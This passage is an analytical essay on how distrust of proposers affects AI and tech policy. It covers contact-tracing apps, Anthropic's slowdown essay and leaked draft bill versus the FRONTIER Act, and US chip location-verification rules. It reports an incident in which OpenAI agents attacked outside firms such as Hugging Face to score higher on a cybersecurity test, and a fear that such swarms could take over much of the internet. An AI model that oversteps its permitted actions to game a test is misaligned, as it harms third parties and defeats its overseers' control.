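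The disclosure's effect on use is hard to determine. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* lists a study in which 54% of respondents had downloaded TraceTogether, and those with more confidence in the government were more likely to have done so. In another, 49% had adopted the app or a small device that did the same job, and the share rose over the study's six months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the disclosure. During 2021 Singapore also required the app or device for entry to many public places. People who felt deceived could not easily stop using it, so high uptake is poor evidence that they had forgiven the government.

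### Whether the British app prevented infections

The best available estimates suggest that the British app worked. Wymant and colleagues studied its first three months, in which it sent about 1.7 million alerts. About 6% of the people alerted later reported a positive test, similar to the 6.9% of close contacts found by human tracers. The app also reached more people, sending 4.4 alerts for each infected user who agreed to share, while human tracers found 1.8 contacts per case.

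The researchers estimated the number of infections prevented in two ways. One was a model based on how many alerts went to infected people, how quickly they arrived and how well the recipients isolated. Its estimate was 284,000 cases averted, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000. Isolation was the weakest input because survey results varied widely. In one survey only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while in others the figure was above 80%, so the researchers chose a value in between.

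The other estimate came from comparing neighbouring areas that had had similar infection rates before the launch. Areas where more people used the app had fewer cases afterwards, which implied that it had averted 594,000 cases (317,000 to 914,000) in a period when about 1.9 million occurred. Careful people may be more likely to install an app and less likely to catch the virus, and the comparison may not have removed all of this bias.

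A software update at the end of October 2020 provides further evidence that the alerts prevented infections. After the update, the app sent 2.9 times as many alerts for each infected user, and its estimated effect on infections grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Kendall and colleagues estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) in its first year.

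These researchers had an interest in the results. Some had originally proposed app-based tracing, and the team behind the one-year estimate included an employee of the agency responsible for the app. But they published their methods and wide uncertainty ranges, and stated that nobody had run a randomised trial. Even the lowest estimates imply a substantial benefit for an app that, according to *Identifying Barriers to the Adoption of Digital Contact Tracing Apps in England*, cost £76 million to develop. That sum excludes what people lost by staying at home.

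Wymant and colleagues estimated that each additional percentage point of the population using the app would reduce cases by 0.8%, based on their model, or 2.3%, based on their comparison of areas. In Dowthwaite and colleagues' survey, about 7% of the sample said they refused the app because they distrusted its builders, which is equivalent to roughly 4% of the whole population. If all of these people had used the app, there might have been 60,000 to 180,000 fewer cases in those three months. This rough estimate assumes that nothing else would have stopped them and that they would have isolated as reliably as the people who chose to install the app.

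## AI companies as proposers of limits on AI

An AI company's reasons for asking for limits on AI are less obvious than a health service's reasons for running a tracing app. How much people can infer about those reasons from the request depends on whether the limits would bind the company and whether they would burden it more than its rivals. Two Anthropic proposals that people could judge this way became public in autumn 2026: an essay urging the industry to slow down and a confidential draft bill that leaked.

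### Capture, hype and distraction

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most powerful AI systems. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said, as quoted in The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026). Critics suspected he wanted a licence that OpenAI could get but newer companies could not. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for state rules that he thought were hurting start-ups.

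Sacks had interests too, as a technology investor serving an administration that wanted fewer state AI laws. But people can check the mechanism he described, in which a fixed compliance cost burdens small firms more than large ones. He has since made the same point about safeguards for advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

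Other critics think the warnings are a form of advertising. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who called them "part fundraising" and "probably a little part ego, too", and a consultant who thinks some executives are sincerely worried. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after it had filed to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing".

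The remaining charge against AI companies is distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies fill public debate with dangers that may arise in the future.

These charges imply different behaviour. A company seeking regulatory capture needs a law to pass, while one seeking publicity needs only the warning and would be content if Congress did nothing. Distraction can happen without anyone intending it, because a sincere warning about extinction takes up as much news coverage as an insincere one.

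### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

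He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

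Companies would keep training models under this plan. Amodei wanted to gain perhaps a year or two for research on making AI safe. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much.

Only the first step committed Anthropic to anything. The rest was little more than talk, since nobody could check whether the company would slow down if its rivals did.

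Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceX, both responded favourably. Altman had already told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some of OpenAI's researchers had gone further by signing the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

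Amodei had less success outside the industry. In November he set out principles for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Terry wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

### Whether the leading company should set the pace

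In *Who Should Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepts that Amodei means what he says but objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

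Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. The plan would make rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs, for example, and would rely on evaluators who may come to depend on the companies they evaluate. He would rather have the government enforce the rules, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

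A slowdown could help or hurt the leading company, depending on the form it takes. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If every company must take twice as long over each improvement, the rival will need a year to reach Anthropic's present level, and the lead doubles. If every company must instead stop at a fixed level of capability until evaluators are satisfied, the rival catches up within six months. Amodei wrote that companies could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he did not expect Anthropic to lose its lead under the plan, but he left the limits vague enough to fit either form.

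The support from Altman and Musk is some evidence against Karpf's claim, because Anthropic's rivals should have disliked a plan that mainly helped Anthropic. But the two men might still have supported a plan that helped all the leading companies at the expense of newer ones, or one that they expected never to take effect.

Karpf also thinks nobody can read the essay neutrally. Readers who trust Amodei will see responsible leadership in it, and readers who think he is a huckster will see more salesmanship. This would be a source effect like the one Cohen found with party labels, though Karpf did not test it.

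His argument is more persuasive about who should write the rules than about whether AI companies should slow down. Amodei asked governments to impose the first step on other companies and said parts of the second would need government support. A legislature could accept Amodei's warning but reject his plan and write stricter limits.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called all three charges "clearly false" and gave three arguments against them.

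The first is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning, have both campaigned about the danger. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he is not worried.

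Several people also risked or gave up money to speak, which is a costly signal of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives, and he probably gave up millions by leaving.

This is good evidence that the worry did not start as company publicity. It is weaker evidence that outsiders and insiders worry equally, since Alexander compares a survey of mostly academic researchers with a list of individuals, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. The questions he reports were also about the danger and about research, and a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still think Amodei's plan is useless.

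Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI companies that would work with an international body.

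Amodei cannot have invented his worry to raise Anthropic's share price. The 2017 record also shows that he favoured cooperation between companies when he had much less to gain from it. But it does not prove that he is choosing the details of a rule impartially nine years later, when they could be worth billions of dollars to his company.

Alexander's remaining argument is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company hoping for capture would have to persuade the public that its product might kill them, then trust angry legislators to write a law that spared it. The New York Times suggests that the public may have believed the executives' warnings, which would make the warnings harmful publicity for the companies. But Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 and was worth $965 billion by June. The warnings probably did not cause that rise, but they did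 not scare investors away either. People also sometimes carry out foolish plans, and a company can profit from a warning without having plotted anything.

Alexander's case against the idea of a conspiracy is strong, but it is little help in judging whether a proposed rule is good. If sincerity led the self-interested proposer in the earlier example to put forward only 50% of bad measures instead of 80%, the chance that its proposal is good would rise from 63% to 73%, still well below the 87% for a disinterested proposer.

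### The leaked bill and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October 2026, the day after Alexander's essay appeared, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced that act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

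The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill cover the same subject and share many parts, so they can be compared unusually closely. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the Act's terms. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe Anthropic's draft.

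| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Cause of harm | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | These, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts such as theft or extortion by an unsupervised model |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The secretary of commerce, by a temporary order that the developer can challenge |
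| Outside evaluators | They register with the department and certify themselves | The department licenses them and must first find them independent of the industry |
| Later rules | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe | The department sets minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and reviews them every year |
| State law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides new state duties on the same three subjects |

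The biggest difference is how the government could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the danger was urgent enough, the secretary would not have to warn the company first. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

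Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to make its own case to a judge before it could block a model. The judge would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators', and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public.

The bills also differ in how they treat evaluators that miss problems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the government to revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the company had failed to fix it. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict. Anthropic's draft has no such penalty. Under both bills, the company would hire its own evaluator, which would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

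The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire an evaluator applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This part of the bill could hardly burden a start-up, so Sacks's mechanism does not apply to it.

### What the critics said

The draft's fiercest critics were people who want strict AI rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the judge to weigh the harm from blocking a model but did not mention the harm from leaving it available. He also thought it would probably make getting a court order against a dangerous model harder than it already was, because it would override state powers.

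Shakeel Hashim, who reported these objections in the newsletter Transformer, added that the draft was rigid because only Congress could strengthen its rules. The draft overrode state laws and did not let the department set standards. He found this indefensible from a company that expected AI to improve so quickly. He also praised parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and on AI that carries out AI research, as improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

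Anthropic at first stood by the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, then answered the critics at length. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply with objections to each part.

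Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He conceded that Anthropic should revise the section on state law. He said that the power to stop models was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. He compared the process with the one for urgent workplace dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, replied that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer.

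### Distrust of the government as a defence

The risk of abuse is a better argument for the court requirement than the comparison with workplaces. A government that can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had already targeted. Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously, but thinks Anthropic has put its own protection first.

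The value of a court requirement depends on how often it would prevent abusive orders and how often it would make the government miss real emergencies. Suppose that missing one real emergency does 100 times as much harm as one abusive order, and that having to persuade a judge makes the government miss 5% of emergencies. The requirement is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than five abusive orders for every real emergency. If it makes the government miss only 1%, it has to prevent more than one. Someone who expects frequent abuse and quick judges can reasonably prefer the draft's process, and would do so whichever company had written it.

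The same distrust does not justify the rest of the draft. Judges are independent of the executive, so telling them to consider the harm a model could do if it isn't blocked would give officials no extra power. Distrust of Washington is a reason to keep the states' powers, but the draft would remove some of them. This distrust might justify keeping political appointees out of the licensing of evaluators, but Congress could have met that concern by writing standards for evaluators into the law, and the draft contains none.

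The FRONTIER Act also has protections against abuse, such as expiry dates, a hearing and reports to Congress. But they would take effect only after a model had been stopped, and 45 days is a long time for a company to lose its best product. Anthropic could have argued for reducing that harm without weakening the evaluators.

### Amodei's statement in December

On 7 December Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic's lobbying in a post on X. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that he had not read it, EconoTimes reports. He said the staff had gone too far by turning a set of ideas into what looked like a complete bill, and that the language on state law was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

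A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), includes a translation of Amodei's post, in which he strongly disagrees with the critic, above all about what Anthropic will do next. He commits the company to supporting internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow self-improving AI, and delays on safety grounds. He writes that federal law should mainly be a floor for state laws, not a ceiling. He ends the passage by promising that Anthropic will support what it has said it will, and that this will soon be clear.

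On state law, this goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which would forbid states to add duties on the subjects it covers. It is also closer to what Anthropic had said before the leak. In June, the company told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Also in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported the CEO's call for a government power to block dangerous AI, which the October draft then made hard to use.

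If Amodei had not read the draft, it is poor evidence that he was insincere in September. But his not having read it would be another reason to be careful with Anthropic's proposals. A company's lobbyists can put forward a text that its chief executive would reject, and a spokesperson can call the text sensible before the chief executive has read it. Legislators who trust Amodei therefore still have to read what his staff send them.

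### How far the objections were about Anthropic

Most objections to the draft were about its content. Critics named particular clauses, explained what each would do and compared them with another bill. They also tended to share Anthropic's stated view of the danger, which made their opposition surprising, and more informative than the same criticism from Sacks would have been.

Overriding state law also drew opposition when others proposed it. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that a three-year override in Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft had brought Trahan "significant pushback". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the Republican congressman Chip Roy called the idea a "non-starter". Some supporters of regulation criticized even the revised bill. The advocacy group ARI titled its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal,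 but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The size of harm is the clearest exception, because both bills use the same figures. News reports presented the figures as Anthropic's idea, in the headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) and the summary of CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that an AI company had invented a generous limit for itself, when Anthropic had taken the limit from California law. Mowshowitz thinks the figures are too high but acknowledges that this complaint was just as valid before. He thinks the Hugging Face incident had made lower limits politically possible.

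Anthropic's reputation for safety also made people angrier. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", and critics held it to a higher standard because they had trusted it more. The same text from a trade association would probably have surprised nobody.

It was also reasonable to consider who wrote the draft, because legislators may assume that the company most worried about AI is proposing the strictest rules anyone could want. A weak bill from Anthropic could therefore keep them from considering stricter rules, while the same bill from a company known to oppose regulation would look like a starting point for negotiation. Mowshowitz similarly worries about the draft serving as an "anchor".

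The draft's reception does not show that it failed because Anthropic wrote it. No member of Congress is known to have introduced the same text under another name. The FRONTIER Act, which others wrote, had not passed either; LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Critics have shown that Anthropic wanted some terms that would have suited it, but they have not shown regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since no law has yet moved in the industry's favour.

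### What the public thinks of industry proposals

Many Americans are suspicious of rules that AI companies propose. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about the purpose of such proposals. Of these, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, nearly two thirds chose the companies' benefit.

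The wording may have raised that figure a little, because the answer described how companies could gain by shaping rules in their favour. The answer is also a judgement about motives, and people can think badly of a proposer's motives and still want the measure.

In the same Verasight poll, 89% of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, which Anthropic was also asking Congress to require that month. Even if the other 11% all distrusted the industry's motives, at least 32% of the whole sample must have distrusted them and still supported review. That is about three quarters of the people who thought the industry's proposals mainly served the companies. But Verasight did not describe independent review as an industry idea, so the poll does not show how many people would have turned against it if it had.

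People also seem to judge an executive's warning separately from the executive. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many respondents took Musk's warnings about AI seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Another report by the firm, *FOCUS POLL*, found that opinions of Grok, his company's chatbot, depended less on the product than on how people already felt about him.

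Focus groups allow a rough comparison between warnings from executives and another kind of evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions held in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to record their reaction as they listen to a script.

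The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August the full story of the Hugging Face incident had come out, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what OpenAI's agents had done. Most people had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive and that the danger no longer sounded like scaremongering.

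This fits the idea that an event persuades people who distrust a speaker, but the groups were small and Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising, which did better. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes, from different participants or from three more weeks of news about AI.

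The July message may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the executives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people respond badly to talk of extinction in general because they avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers with no link to their own lives. A vivid story would help with the last problem no matter who told it. But this explanation does not account for why liberals and conservatives responded differently to the same message from the same three men.

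A randomised experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same warning and changing only whether it came from an AI executive, an independent scientist or no named source.

The executives' failure to persuade conservatives did little to reduce support for the proposed rules. In the July groups, people backed all six measures that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. These measures included government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reporting. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more willing to accept specific measures.

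## Governments as proposers of controls on AI

People can distrust a government's motives as easily as a company's, and a government usually has more power to abuse. In the 1990s, this distrust broadened the opposition to key escrow, which the US government had built into its Clipper chip. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has since cited the Clipper chip as a warning against government control of AI hardware.

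The dispute is over a plan to verify where exported AI chips are. The United States limits China's access to the best chips to keep the Chinese military from benefiting from them, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Smugglers get around the limits by buying through companies in other countries. In May 2025, legislators from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check that nobody has diverted exported chips to places such as China.

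### How a chip could show where it is

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how one check could work, using the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a short message to the chip.
2. The chip uses its own secret key to authenticate its reply, so that another chip cannot answer in its place.
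3. The landmark measures how long the reply took, which limits how far away the chip can be.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 500 km. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

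The location check does not identify a chip's building or even its city, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its precision as relatively low. That is often good enough for a rule about countries, but it causes problems near borders. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within about a millisecond for the check to rule out China.

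An owner can hide a chip's location by delaying its replies, but the chip then fails to show that it is where it should be. A smuggler gains more by making the replies faster. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes, so a checker who expects ordinary delays could mistake a distant chip on a fast private line for a nearby one. Someone who took over a landmark could also falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific site.

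The reply need not describe the chip's work. This protects the owner's data, but also means a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet and the chips would still pass the check. Congress is considering a separate bill on remote access. The check also cannot track a chip through shipping and storage, or locate one that never connects to the network, although officials would at least know which chip to look for.

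The method is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip's built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip. Inspectors can also visit data centres, but visits cost more and people can fool the inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial numbers.

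### Nvidia's use of the Clipper precedent

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could shut down important systems. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI.

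Reber called the Clipper chip a policy and technical failure, but his account is partly wrong. He wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software. The flaw Blaze found let users block police access but did not expose anyone's calls. Reber was right that key escrow created a central weakness and that government access put customers off.

The post is also mainly about kill switches, which a location check does not need. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the original bill left open the possibility of kill switches. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text explicitly rules out requiring kill switches, backdoors or spyware.

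Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the H100 prototype supports Foster's account, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location checks based on the same principle.

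### Suspicion in China

Nvidia also had to reassure the Chinese government. Shortly before Reber's post, China's Cyberspace Administration had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were worried about "tracking and positioning" and that Nvidia published its answer in English and Chinese. The denial was weak evidence that the chips had no backdoors, since Nvidia would probably have issued it either way.

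Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious. American legislators were openly asking for tracking, and the Snowden documents had described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. The officials may also have wanted to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips.

Foreign distrust was a serious problem for key escrow because American companies needed to sell escrowed products abroad. Chinese distrust matters less for location checks, because their purpose is to keep restricted chips out of China. The trust of customers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia matters more, and these customers might benefit from the checks. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that reliable checks could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face wider export controls.

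Customers also have fewer alternatives than they did in the 1990s. Anyone who disliked Clipper could use free encryption software, but only a few companies can design and make advanced AI chips. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China before Washington tightened the rules, so the Chinese government's suspicions had evidently not deterred them.

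### Who could switch the chips off

The Clipper comparison is weakest for a simple location check. Clipper sent the police an encrypted copy of the key to each conversation, whereas a location check only has to establish which chip answered and how quickly. The method can be public, unlike Clipper's cipher, because knowing it would not let anyone send a signal faster than light.

The comparison becomes much stronger if somebody can also disable the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would work only with a valid licence, and suggest that governments could deactivate chips found in countries under export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes requiring chips to have periodic authorisation from the company that provides the computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which a special processor on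 the chip would need a continuing supply of signed certificates from an outside party.

Whoever issues these certificates could disable the chips by withholding them. A foreign hospital or ministry would then depend on the issuer's goodwill, just as Clipper's users would have depended on the escrow agents. An official who secretly decrypted a call might never be caught, but the owner of a disabled chip would notice at once. This should discourage casual abuse, though it would offer little protection in a war or trade dispute, when a government might want the shutdown to be noticed.

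One remedy is to divide the power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes multiparty control, in which several parties must approve before a developer can begin training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time). Clipper also divided power, but both of its escrow agents belonged to the executive branch. Multiparty control will reassure a foreign customer only if at least one party is independent of the US government.

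Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and a chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. People who see location checks as a first step toward remote control therefore have some evidence for their view, as did those who feared that Clipper would lead to a ban on other encryption. But this is one congressman's plan, not government policy, and Congress could pass the first bill and reject the second.

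### How the chip bill gained support

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department chooses among about four options in that version, one of which is location signals. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that another option is "periodic" inspections, which need not be surprise visits. Owners could therefore move the evidence before inspectors arrived, a flaw that does not depend on who proposes the measure.

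Nvidia, the bill's most important opponent, lost much of its credibility in November, when news organisations reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner in Singapore. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips and suspects the former executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was developing for limits on chip exports, and legislators pressed for at least four bills on the subject.

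At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said, "At the core is the issue of trust." He asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

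The technical case for location checks had hardly changed since the summer. Legislators had new evidence that smuggling was a problem, which is a good reason to support the bill, but they had also lost some trust in the company that objected to it. People can discount an objection because of who makes it, just as they can discount a proposal. Such distrust helped the government in the chip debate, after hurting it in the Clipper debate.

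Nvidia then adopted a version of the measure itself. Two days before the hearing, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits. This was a partial reversal, since Reber had approved in 2025 of software tools that customers used with their knowledge and consent, but a tool that customers must use for government audits is much closer to what Congress wanted. Nvidia may have preferred to run the checks itself or hoped to avoid a stricter law.

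Congress had still not passed the Chip Security Act in early December. Its supporters hoped to include it in the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 7 December IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to approve export-control legislation in the defence bill without delay. Distrust of the state had not stopped the Chip Security Act from getting this far, although foreign customers had not yet responded to a mandatory check.

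### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American AI companies have a more recent reason than Clipper to fear government power. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger the security of government systems.

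In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

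The rulings do not necessarily contradict each other. A supplier that can alter a model may pose a real risk, and officials may still use that risk as an excuse to punish the supplier.

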